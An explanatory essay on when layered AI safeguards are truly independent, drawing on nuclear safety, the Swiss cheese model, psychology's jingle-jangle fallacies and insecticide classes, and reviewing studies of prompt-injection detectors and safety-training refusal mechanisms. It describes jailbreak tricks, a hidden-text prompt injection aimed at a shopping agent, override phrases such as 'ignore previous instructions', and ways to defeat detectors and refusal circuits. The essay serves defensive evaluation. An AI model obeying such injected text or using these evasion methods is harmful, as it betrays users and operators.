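# When Two AI Safety Mitigations Are Really Different and When One Is the Other Under a New Name

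## What is an AI safety mitigation, and why does it matter how many separate ones there are?

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI safety mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". This covers both a program that screens users' messages and a policy that protects employees who report a danger. Much of the work on mitigations concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text in reply to a prompt. It also concerns agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email or running code.

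No known mitigation works every time, so developers use several at once and often argue that the combination is safe even though no single part is. This argument can be sound, but it depends on the parts failing in different circumstances, which different names don't guarantee. Two filters from different companies may miss exactly the same messages, in which case the second adds no protection.

### The main kinds of mitigation

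Safety training changes the model itself. In its most common form, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training shifts the first model towards answers the second model predicts they will rate highly. If the raters consistently prefer a refusal over instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse.

A protective system prompt does not change the model itself. A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the user's messages. A bank, for example, might use it to tell the model never to reveal one customer's data to another. The model usually follows the instruction, but nothing forces it to. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), which proposes a framework for enforcing policies on generative AI, calls such texts "Pretty Please" prompts.

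Other safeguards are separate from the main model. A guard model only classifies prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. If someone asks how to synthesise a nerve agent, the guard model flags the request and the user gets a refusal, whatever the main model would have answered. An LLM judge does similar work, but it is a general language model instead of a specialised one. An operator might use it to check whether a bank transfer that an AI agent proposes matches what the customer wanted.

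A probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a text. It might flag a text when the activations resemble those that harmful requests produced in the past. One system can have several probes. For example, the stack in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) has two that read the same network at different depths.

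Fixed rules involve no learning. A rule might block every command that deletes files outside a certain folder, regardless of the reason the agent gives. Human review adds a person to the process, such as an employee who must approve each payment above a set amount before the agent can make it.

Organisational measures act on people and decisions. A company may release a model to a small group first and widen access only after safety checks, or verify the identity of customers who want to use it for sensitive biology. Such measures make up a large part of the field. Saeri and colleagues sort mitigations into four categories, of which only one is technical and the others cover governance, operations and transparency.

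A model's safeguards are the technical mitigations built into or around it, and several safeguards on one system form a stack. Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent to make a fraudulent transfer. A guard model may stop the message before the agent sees it. If it doesn't, the agent may refuse because of its safety training or system prompt. If the agent goes ahead, a probe may raise an alarm while it works, and a fixed rule or a human reviewer may block the transfer. Harm gets through only if all of these safeguards fail on the same request.

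### How safeguards fail

Some failures are accidents. For example, an agent might misread an instruction and delete the wrong records, and the reviewer might be too busy to notice. But much of the research is about people who try to make safeguards fail, and it uses a few terms of its own.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Attackers have written harmful requests in Morse code, translated them into languages rare in the training data, and split them into steps that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, the attacker, who need not be the user, hides instructions in material that the model will read while it works. For example, an attacker might use white text on a web page to order a shopping agent to send the customer's card details elsewhere.

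The miss rate of a safeguard is the share of harmful cases it lets through. A guard model that passes 10 of 200 harmful prompts has a miss rate of 5%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker obtains the harmful result. The two can differ a lot on the same data, because the main model may still refuse a prompt that the guard model passes, or give an answer that is useless to the attacker.

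Neither figure means much without the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a common drug, for example, usually has a good reason. Any safeguard could bring its miss rate to zero by refusing everything. False refusals also limit how many safeguards a developer can stack when each one can block a request by itself. Differences between the safeguards make this problem worse. If five safeguards each block 2% of harmless requests, the stack blocks 10% when no two block the same ones, but only 2% when they all block the same ones.

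A safeguard's miss rate also depends on whether the attacker adapts during the test. A static attack, such as running a published collection of old jailbreaks against a new filter, stays the same whatever safeguard it meets. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees what the safeguard stops and revises the attempt until something works. A filter that stops every prompt in a published collection may fail within an hour against someone who can rewrite the prompts, so a miss rate from a static test is weak evidence of how well a safeguard would stop a determined attacker.

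### Defence in depth

Defence in depth is the engineering strategy of relying on several protections so that safety survives the failure of some. The nuclear industry has worked it out in the most detail. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes five levels: careful design that prevents abnormal operation, control systems, emergency safety systems, the management of severe accidents, and the emergency response outside the plant. It calls the independence of the levels "a key element". A fire, flood or earthquake can both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it, so plants keep redundant safety systems physically apart. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), an addendum on small modular reactors, returns to this problem. Several such reactors on one site may share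 a control room or a pool, so a single event could affect more than one of them.

Most AI researchers know the idea through the image of Swiss cheese slices, which the psychologist James Reason (2000) used in *Human error* to describe the defences of a hospital or an aircraft. The slices include engineered defences such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons and pilots, and procedures. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

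Reason wrote that mishaps are far from random and tend to recur in patterns. He traced many of the holes to latent conditions, such as understaffing or a bad design decision, which can lie dormant for years. The same condition may make holes in more than one slice. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, instead describes the holes as opening and closing "at random". Perneger also surveyed 85 health-care professionals who said they knew the model well, and found that they disagreed about what its parts stood for. Asked how to make the system safer, 76 of them chose plugging a hole, and only 27 chose adding a slice.

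The glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model* from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) illustrates the difficulty. Three checks protect a patient from surgery on the wrong side of the body: the labels on the X-rays, a mark the surgeon makes on the patient's skin at their first meeting, and a second look at the records and the mark in the operating room. In an emergency, when these checks are most needed, all three can fail at once. The technician hurries and mislabels the film, the patient is unconscious, and the surgeon first sees the patient in the operating room.

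### Multiplying the chances of failure

Defence in depth is appealing partly because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), a paper on the conditions that might defeat several safety techniques together, gives an example. Suppose a developer replaces a single technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, and harm requires all ten to fail, the chance of harm drops from one in a hundred to 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in ten billion.

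But if the ten techniques always fail together, the chance of harm is one in ten. That is the same as with any one of them alone, and ten times as high as with the single technique from the start of the example.

Both results follow from the rule that the chance of two protections failing together equals the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. You can use the second protection's ordinary failure rate for that last number only if the failures are independent. Suppose two filters each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts. If the misses are independent, about 10 prompts get past both. If the filters miss the same prompts, 100 do. If they miss entirely different prompts, none do, so independence is not the best case. Each filter's miss rate is 10% in all three situations, so those rates alone don't determine how many prompts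 get past both.

Few people would expect ten real protections to overlap perfectly, but even a small overlap makes the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that one harmful case in a hundred defeats all ten protections, perhaps because it is in a language that none of them handles, and that they fail independently on all other cases. Each protection still fails one time in ten overall. The stack now lets through about one case in a hundred, which is a hundred million times the rate given by multiplying the ten failure rates together. Adding an eleventh protection with the same blind spot would not lower that rate.

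Chemical plants have long used a formal version of this multiplication, called layers of protection analysis. The analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each layer of protection. If a pump fails once in ten years and two layers each fail one time in a hundred, the accident should happen once in 100,000 years. According to *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), the layers must be independent of one another and of the initiating event, and where they are not, the analyst has to use a more elaborate method, such as fault tree analysis.

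So an analyst may not include every safeguard on the site when multiplying failure probabilities. According to the consultancy Primatech's note *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, if an operator's mistake starts an accident, the analyst should take no credit for the same operator's intervention to stop it. Where one cause could disable several layers, Primatech advises taking credit for only one of them.

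### Names on a list and separate chances to stop harm

AI developers have no such settled practice, and writers on AI safety differ in how much they assume about whether protections fail independently. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of protections for agents, presents them as complementary layers that each address a different failure mode, meaning a condition under which a protection has a real chance of not working. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) treats it as a key unanswered question whether the layers fail independently enough to give real assurance. Independence is "the resource that defence in depth spends", according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software that AI systems write, defend and test.

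There is evidence that combining safeguards can help. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined filtering dangerous material out of the training data with circuit-breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts on something harmful. Models with both safeguards resisted some attacks better than models with data filtering alone, including prompts that supply worked examples for the model to imitate. This does not establish that the two safeguards are independent, since two that overlap a good deal would also do better than one.

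The number of safeguards in a system depends on how they are counted. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on a stack of seven: two filters that look at the surface of the text, a safety classifier, a prefix that primes the model to refuse, a check on whether small changes to the prompt alter the outcome, and two probes. These seven safeguards are of five kinds. Counting them by what they rely on might give a still lower number, because the prefix and both probes work through the same model. *From Alignment to Access Control* is strict in this respect and counts a model with a protective prompt and extra safety training as a single layer of defense that lets fewer attacks through.

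Physical security has the same problem. The fences and locked doors around a nuclear site all depend on somebody responding, even though they look like separate layers. Gregoire points out in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that they only detect or delay an intruder. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends safeguards that rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that a single corrupted sensor or belief does not defeat every layer.

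Counting the entries in a list of mitigations, such as the 831 that Saeri and colleagues collected, gives the number of names. The multiplication requires the number of separate chances to stop a given harm, and there is no fixed ratio between the two numbers.

The correct count also depends on its purpose. Primatech notes that the same safeguard may qualify as an independent layer in one hazard scenario and not in another. Two guard models from different companies, running on different servers, count as two protections against a server crash because one keeps working when the other stops. But if neither can read Morse code, the second adds no protection against requests written in it. Similarly, when a bank uses a model, the developer is responsible for the safety training and the bank for the protective system prompt, so a regulator who wants to know each party's duties has good reason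 to list both. An engineer who wants to multiply their miss rates, however, has to worry that one well-made jailbreak will defeat both by getting the model to disregard its instructions.

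## What could it mean for two mitigations to be the same?

A bank that runs two guard models might ask whether it really has two protections. Its engineers could compare the product names, the code, how each model works, or the messages each one misses, and these comparisons may give different answers. The table lists seven such comparisons, from the most superficial to the one most directly related to how much harm gets through.

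| Criterion | Two mitigations are the same if | Evidence needed | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | they have the same label | the documents that list them | a regulator comparing company reports |
| Implementation | they run the same code and model, with the same settings, at the same point in the system | access to code and configuration | an auditor checking that a listed safeguard exists and is not a second copy |
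| Mechanism | they prevent harm by the same causal process | design documents, and experiments that disable part of the process | a designer choosing what to build next |
| Failure modes | the same conditions give both a real chance of not working | tests under each condition, such as rare languages or very long documents | a regulator deciding where nobody should rely on the system |
| Inputs missed | they let the same harmful cases through | both verdicts on every case in a shared test set | an auditor checking a claimed miss rate for the stack |
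| Attacks that succeed | an attack that beats one also beats the other | adaptive attacks on each, replayed against the other | an attacker, or a tester hired to act as one |
| Added coverage | the second stops nothing that the first lets through | the misses of the stack with and without the second | a designer deciding whether the second is worth its cost and its false refusals |

Of the kinds of sameness, only sameness of implementation guarantees all those below it. If two safeguards run the same code and model with the same settings on the same text, they give the same verdicts, randomness aside, so they miss the same things and the second adds nothing. A second copy of a guard model can still help if it runs at a different point in the system. If one copy screens prompts and another screens responses, the second can stop a harmful answer to a prompt that the first one passed.

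The other links are weaker. A shared name implies nothing about the rest of the table. A shared mechanism makes shared failure modes likely but doesn't guarantee them, and safeguards with the same failure mode can still miss different requests. For example, two filters that each let through half of the harmful requests in Swahili might let through different halves. If two safeguards have identical misses on a test set, using both catches nothing more on that test than using one, though an adaptive attack may still beat one and not the other.

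Unlike most ways of comparing two mitigations, added coverage depends on which one is already in place. Suppose filter A misses 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and filter B misses the same 50 and 100 others. Although the filters miss different sets of prompts, adding B to A stops no more prompts, while adding A to B stops another 100.

### How mechanism and misses come apart

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and also puts a probe on its activations to flag them. The two mitigations work differently, and different teams may have built them, but both depend on how the model represents the request. If someone asks for a nerve agent in the jargon of an obscure hobby, the model may not represent the request as dangerous. In that case, the model answers and the probe doesn't flag the request.

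Suppose two guard models have the same architecture, training method and job, but one was trained on English chat logs and the other on requests in forty languages. The first will probably miss harmful messages in Thai that the second catches, while the second may miss English slang that was common in the chat logs. The two models are the same mitigation if we judge by mechanism, but they are clearly different if we judge by which inputs they miss.

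An engineer who wants to multiply two mitigations' miss rates should compare which attacks each one misses. Their mechanisms are still worth knowing, because a test set only contains attacks that somebody has thought of. An engineer who knows that a probe and a refusal depend on the same model knows where to look for joint failures that the test set doesn't contain yet.

### One thing with two names, and two things with one name

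Psychologists have struggled with a similar problem for more than a century, because they measure traits that can't be seen, using questionnaires that anyone can name. They distinguish the jangle fallacy, which is believing that two things are different because they have different names, from the jingle fallacy, which is believing that two things are the same because they share a name. Both errors are easy to make in a field as crowded as psychology. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, report that a database of psychological tests holds more than 38,000 constructs (the traits or states that tests are meant to capture) and 43,000 measures. According to *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, 15 different tests in that database are called "job satisfaction scale".

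Grit is a well-known suspected case of jangle. Its proponents define it as perseverance of effort and consistency of interest in pursuing long-term goals. Critics replied that psychology already called this conscientiousness, the "Big Five" personality trait that covers being organised, productive and responsible. *Much ado about grit* (2017), a meta-analysis of 88 samples with 66,807 people, found a very strong correlation between the two. *New wine in an old bottle?* (Schmidt, Lechner and Danner, 2020) gives this correlation as 0.84, so the two share about 70% of their variance.

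That doesn't settle the dispute, because the other 30% might be the part that matters. Researchers therefore also ask whether grit improves a prediction that already uses conscientiousness, which is close to asking about added coverage. *Beyond standardized measures* (Schammler, Persike and Weber, 2026) summarises the meta-analysis as finding that grit as a whole added essentially nothing to the prediction of academic performance, but that its perseverance component did add something.

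Schmidt and colleagues compared the two components of grit directly in a sample of 1,244 people. Perseverance was almost indistinguishable from productiveness, an established component of conscientiousness, whereas consistency of interest seemed to measure something distinct. But consistency was the weaker predictor in the meta-analysis, so the more distinctive part of grit is apparently the less useful one. Similarly, a filter that works on a new principle may catch only cases that the rest of the stack already catches.

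Whether two mitigations count as the same can also depend on which outcome is measured. *Associations of growth mindset, grit, and self-compassion with subjective vitality* describes research in sport where grit improved the prediction of some results but not others. In their own study of a school training programme, Schammler and colleagues found that scores for grit and self-discipline correlated at 0.76. They reported both scores but interpreted them jointly, not as independent evidence. A safety report could treat two overlapping safeguards the same way, without first deciding whether they are one safeguard or two.

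There is also no natural cut-off for how similar two mitigations must be to count as the same. *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* uses a language model to search for both fallacies automatically, by comparing the wording of tests with the wording of their labels. The number of fallacies found depended on the cut-off for equivalence, and the researchers saw no single right one. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*, proposes ways to derive a cut-off for a different comparison, between the things each measure correlates with. Anyone who reports how many distinct mitigations there are has also chosen a cut-off, and ought to state it.

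Such a search could find AI mitigations whose descriptions read alike, but that alone would not justify merging them. Wulff and Mata warn that two things with similar meanings are not necessarily the same. For example, a person's reported stress and the level of a stress hormone in their blood sound closely related, but there can be good theoretical reasons to keep them apart.

Merging also does nothing about the jingle fallacy. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that researchers pay it too little attention, partly because standard statistical tools are good at finding redundancy but poor at finding different things under one label. Researchers who treat every naming problem as redundancy may merge things that ought to stay separate.

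"Red teaming" is an example of the jingle fallacy. Broadly, it means looking for a system's flaws by trying to make it misbehave, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on its scope, structure or assessment criteria. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, whereas a risk management expert described something closer to content moderation done in advance. In other cases, one AI system writes the attacks and another judges whether they worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that this makes red teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarking.

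If two companies both list red teaming, one may have paid specialists to attack its model for weeks while the other ran an automated test overnight. The effect on risk also depends on whether each company then fixes the flaws it finds or delays the release. "Risk management" is just as loose a term. Saeri and colleagues placed 125 of their 831 mitigations under that heading and found that the documents defined it inconsistently. They also cite a survey of AI experts in which 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management.

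Jangle errors make a list of mitigations look longer than it should, and jingle errors make it look shorter. An auditor who only removes duplicates corrects the first error but not the second, so the final count may be too low.

### How pest control groups insecticides

Farmers face a practical version of this problem. When an insecticide stopped working in the 1950s and 1960s, the industry usually recommended another. The replacement frequently came from the same chemical class, because few classes existed, according to *Insecticide resistance management and industry* (Sparks, Storer and colleagues, 2021). In 1984 the manufacturers set up the Insecticide Resistance Action Committee (IRAC), which now publishes a classification of insecticides by mode of action, meaning roughly where in the insect's body the chemical acts and what it does there.

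IRAC's *Mode of Action Classification Scheme* (2026) groups insecticides by how they act on the pest. Organophosphates, for example, kill insects by blocking an enzyme that their nerves need. Occasionally an insect has a mutation in that enzyme that keeps the chemical from working properly. The insect survives the spraying and breeds, and after enough generations the product fails. Other chemicals that act on the same enzyme are then likely to fail too, even if the farmer has never used them. This is called cross-resistance. Carbamates block the same enzyme, so IRAC puts both families in Group 1, which contains about 90 active ingredients. All of these count as one option for a farmer who has to switch products. IRAC advises against treating successive generations of a pest with products from the same group.

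IRAC's insecticide groups 4, 5 and 14 all act on one type of nerve receptor, but IRAC keeps them separate because they act on it in different ways. By analogy, if two safeguards read the same model, that is a reason to suspect that they fail together, but not proof.

IRAC also grades its evidence. For most nerve poisons, it finds strong evidence that they kill insects by acting on the named target. For the miticide propargite, researchers know only that the chemical affects a certain protein, not whether this is how it works. For buprofezin, the target is unknown or poorly characterised. A list of AI mitigations could adopt this practice by noting beside each entry how good the evidence for its mechanism is.

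The principle of grouping protections by a shared cause of failure, whatever their names or manufacturers, carries over best. Even in pest control, though, the groups don't capture every shared cause. Some insects evolve enzymes that break down chemicals before they reach their targets, or a body surface that lets less of the chemical in, and either change can protect them against several groups at once. Where such resistance is known, IRAC tells growers to change their rotation to account for it. Similarly, the probe and the refusal work differently, but a single weakness in the model they both depend on can defeat them both.

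The comparison with insecticides is weaker in other respects. Biochemists can often identify the protein an insecticide acts on, but researchers usually can't point to the part of a guard model that stops a given prompt. Researchers would therefore have to group AI safeguards largely by their observed failures, which the groups are supposed to predict.

Farmers also rotate insecticides over time to slow the evolution of resistance, while a stack applies all its safeguards to the same request. A closer match to a stack is a genetically modified crop with several traits that each act against the same pest, which Sparks and colleagues call pyramided traits. IRAC notes that its guidance for such crops isn't based on rotation. Even this match is imperfect, because insects don't plan. A population needs the right mutations to turn up by chance, but an attacker can read the documentation of two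 filters and write one prompt with a trick for each.

### Seven detectors from seven fields

We can test the criteria on a claim from *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026). The paper observes that most open-source tools for detecting prompt injection rely on two methods: fixed rules that search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and trained classifiers. It proposes seven techniques from other fields and describes each as "architecturally independent" of both methods.

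The seven are quite varied:

- Forensic linguistics supplies a detector of sudden changes in writing style, which might mark the place where an attacker's text begins.
- Bioinformatics supplies an algorithm for aligning biological sequences, here used to match a text against known attacks despite synonyms and filler words.
- Materials science supplies the idea of fatigue: a tracker notices when one source keeps sending messages that a detector almost blocks, and then lowers that detector's threshold for that source.
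- Network security supplies decoy tools that no honest task requires, so that an agent calling one has probably been hijacked.
- Economics supplies a prediction market that would weight each detector by its past accuracy.
- Signal analysis would look for spikes in how surprising a small language model finds each word.
- Compiler theory would supply a way to track which data came from untrusted sources.

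Munirathinam has implemented the first four, and the other three are designs.

Two mitigations with different origins are very likely to have different code and fairly likely to have different mechanisms. But a detector's failures depend on its inputs and on the examples its designer used to build and tune it, and detectors based on ideas from distant fields can share both.

Some of the seven depend on other detectors by design. The fatigue tracker counts near misses, so it can't count an attack that no detector rates as even slightly suspicious. The prediction market would only combine scores from other detectors. The decoy tools and the data tracking are more plausibly independent, because they depend on what an agent does and where its data came from, and much less on how an attack is worded.

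The alignment detector is a mixed case. Its database holds 187 known attack phrases, which Munirathinam took from the existing fixed rules. It therefore searches for the same attacks more flexibly, and a kind of attack that the rule writers never considered will probably escape both. The flexibility did help on a public set of 60 attacks, many of them paraphrased, where the rules alone caught 1 and the rules with the detector caught 14. On another set, where the rules already caught 978 of 1,000 attacks, the detector added 2. It also raised the number of false alarms on 339 harmless prompts from 3 to 13.

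Munirathinam built a set of 80 documents, 30 of which contained attacks. The rules alone caught 24 attacks. Adding either the style detector or the alignment detector raised this to 30, and adding both caught no more. Both detectors caught the six attacks the rules missed because both reacted to the same feature, commands written in capital letters. On this set, the two detectors provided the same protection, even though one came from linguistics and the other from bioinformatics.

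Munirathinam replies that the difference shows up across datasets, since the alignment detector works on short texts, where the style detector is switched off, and the style detector should be useful on long documents. That is a fair argument, but a later test counted against its second part. Of 50 new business documents, 30 contained injected instructions in the same polite tone as the surrounding text, and the style detector found none of them. The rules and both detectors together caught 22, which Munirathinam takes as evidence that the techniques work well in combination. The result does show that the combined system can still catch injections when one part fails. But the test didn't run the rules alone, so we can't tell how many of the 22 the alignment detector added.

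The adaptive attacks are stronger evidence that the two detectors are distinct. The alignment detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none once their usual words were replaced with synonyms missing from its list. The style detector ignores texts shorter than 100 tokens (roughly, words), so it went from catching all 20 attacks to catching none when they were shortened. The alignment detector still caught 8 of those 20 shortened attacks, so a trick that defeats one detector does not necessarily defeat the other.

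But one message can use both tricks. "Recite your operational briefing", an example from the synonym test, is four words long and would also get past the style detector. Munirathinam ran the 20 shortened attacks through the full set of 34 detectors, which blocked them all. Only one detector, an ordinary trained classifier, flagged every attack. Without it, the other 33 blocked 14 of the 20.

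## Do differently named safety-training methods change a model in the same way?

A developer might list supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and training on reasoning as three separate mitigations, though each can teach a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent. By the mechanism criterion, they are distinct only if they make the model refuse through different internal processes. Researchers can partly check this by examining the trained models' internals.

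A developer who applies two training methods to one model, one after the other, ends up with a single set of weights, whether or not the methods change it in the same way. The second method may lower the model's miss rate, but the model still has only one chance to refuse a request, so multiplying a miss rate for each method wouldn't give the combined rate. To compare the methods, researchers train separate copies of the same model, one with each method, and look at how the copies differ.

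### Ways to train a refusal

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, raising the probability it assigns to each word of those answers. For a harmful request, the good answer is usually a refusal. The model learns by imitating the good answers, and the training includes no examples of answers to avoid.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the model with a frozen copy made before this training. For any answer y, let r(y) = log(p(y)/p₀(y)), where p(y) is the probability the model now gives the answer and p₀(y) is the probability the frozen copy gives it. Training minimises the loss −log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)]), where β is a positive constant and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and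 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does not use the frozen copy. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes it as combining supervised learning with an odds-ratio preference term. ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and penalises the model if the odds of the rejected answer are too high in comparison.

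In reasoning-based fine-tuning, the example answers begin with a written explanation of why the request is harmful or safe. The training rule is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and only the example text differs. Based on the formulas alone, reasoning-based fine-tuning should therefore be the method most similar to supervised fine-tuning.

### How researchers compare mechanisms

A model's activations at one layer are a few thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers compute a "refusal direction" by averaging the points for many harmful prompts and subtracting the average for many harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that removing this direction from chat models' activations largely disabled refusal, while adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

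If two models started from the same base model, researchers can measure the angle between their refusal directions. They usually report its cosine, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 is far above chance even though the angle is 60 degrees.

Activation patching tests which parts of a model cause it to refuse. The researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt but replaces the activations at one layer with those from a harmless prompt. If the model becomes more likely to comply, that layer contributes to the refusal. The same test works on smaller components, such as attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word separately.

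A refusal circuit is a set of components that together produce refusal. To compare two circuits, researchers often divide the number of components they share by the number of distinct components across both. If two circuits have 100 components each and share 50, their overlap is 50/150, or one third.

### Three methods on three models

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) applied supervised fine-tuning, reasoning-based fine-tuning and ORPO to the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant.

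Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were ordinary requests and 4,000 came from a safety dataset called BeaverTails. ORPO also needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so it used 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails instead. The training data was therefore the same only for the two kinds of fine-tuning, although the paper describes it as fixed across methods. ORPO apparently used no ordinary requests, so some of its effects may come from the data rather than the method.

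They then tested each model on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, 420 from StrongREJECT, and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Base model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
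| | supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | reasoning-based | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | reasoning-based | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | reasoning-based | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

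ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons, although its lead over reasoning-based training for Qwen3 on StrongREJECT is within the margin of error. A summary in the paper's appendix says reasoning-based training reduced attacks the most, which doesn't fit these figures. On Gemma-2, reasoning-based training led to far fewer false refusals than either other method.

The refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-based training. This held for all three base models, contrary to what one would expect from the formulas. In the later layers of Gemma-2, the cosine similarity between the supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. In Llama and Qwen3, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle layers after either of these methods, but strengthened gradually through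 the whole network after reasoning-based training.

The patching results are less consistent across base models. In Gemma-2, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal evenly over many components, while reasoning-based training concentrated it in a few MLP blocks. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning, whereas after ORPO the effect was spread across MLP blocks. In Qwen3, MLP blocks had the largest effects under every method. Because the circuit also depends on the base model, a developer can't infer it from the name of the method.

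Some of these measurements are also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled prompts, the new rankings of Gemma-2's components correlated with the original ranking at an average of only 0.45 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for reasoning-based training. In two runs under matched conditions, the same ORPO model refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run and complied with them in the other.

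Reasoning-based training may look different from the other methods only because of when the measurements are taken. A model that writes out its reasoning first can settle on a refusal later than one that answers at once, so measurements at the end of the prompt may compare the two at different stages of the same process. Llama is some evidence against this explanation. After reasoning-based training, it often refused direct requests without writing any reasoning, yet its refusal direction still differed from those of the other two methods.

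### Evidence for a common mechanism

Other studies suggest that the methods have much in common. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers. They trained small models on an artificial language in which a task such as "design" is harmful only when paired with certain objects, such as a bomb rather than a bicycle.

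All three methods made the same kind of small change to the MLP weights. The change mostly affected unsafe inputs, moving them towards the weights' null space, the set of inputs that the weights turn into zero. Jailbreaks worked because their activations resembled those of safe inputs, so the change hardly affected them. In this experiment, the methods shared both a mechanism and a weakness. Jain and colleagues found supporting evidence in Llama models, but those were finished chat models and not copies trained with one method each, so the comparison between methods rests on the artificial language.

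The methods may also be strengthening refusal circuits that models already have. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched three models for small sets of MLP neurons that could produce refusals by themselves. It found such circuits, with less than 1% of the parameters, even before any safety training. Disabling them raised the attack success rate from 33–48% to about 90%.

They then restricted safety training to the neurons in the circuit. For Llama-3-8B, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 50.3% to 5.7% with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.6% with DPO, so both methods can work through the same neurons. But training other neurons can also work, since DPO on a random set of the same size lowered the rate to 6.9%.

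Different safety-training methods may also change similar parts of a model. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied parts of the weights from two safety-trained models of different families into matching models without that training. In both families, copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. They also ran six searches that copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers, adding the most useful block at each step, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six. The two models differed in data and architecture as well as safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

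In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's weights that affect only safety. They took the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five models, then trained the models further on either mathematics or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions preserved more of its effect than keeping a random part of the same size. This held for both mathematical skill and harmfulness, so the directions seem to matter for learning in general.

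The finding also held with DPO as the safety training, in a test on one model with about a billion parameters. This means that neither form of training kept safety separate from general learning. It is limited evidence that the methods share a mechanism, because they could mix the two in quite different ways.

### When DPO and ORPO behave differently

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about merging DPO and ORPO in a list of mitigations just because both are called preference optimisation. The study compared six training methods by using each to train models on the same data from ordinary tasks such as school mathematics. Training on such tasks can weaken refusal as a side effect.

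With little training, the methods left the models about equally vulnerable to jailbreaks. With more training, supervised fine-tuning and DPO led to the steepest rises in attack success, while ORPO had the lowest rate. On this evidence, DPO is more like supervised fine-tuning than like ORPO, although DPO and ORPO both have "preference optimization" in their names. An auditor who relied on names would mistakenly group DPO with ORPO (the jingle fallacy) and separate it from supervised fine-tuning (the jangle fallacy).

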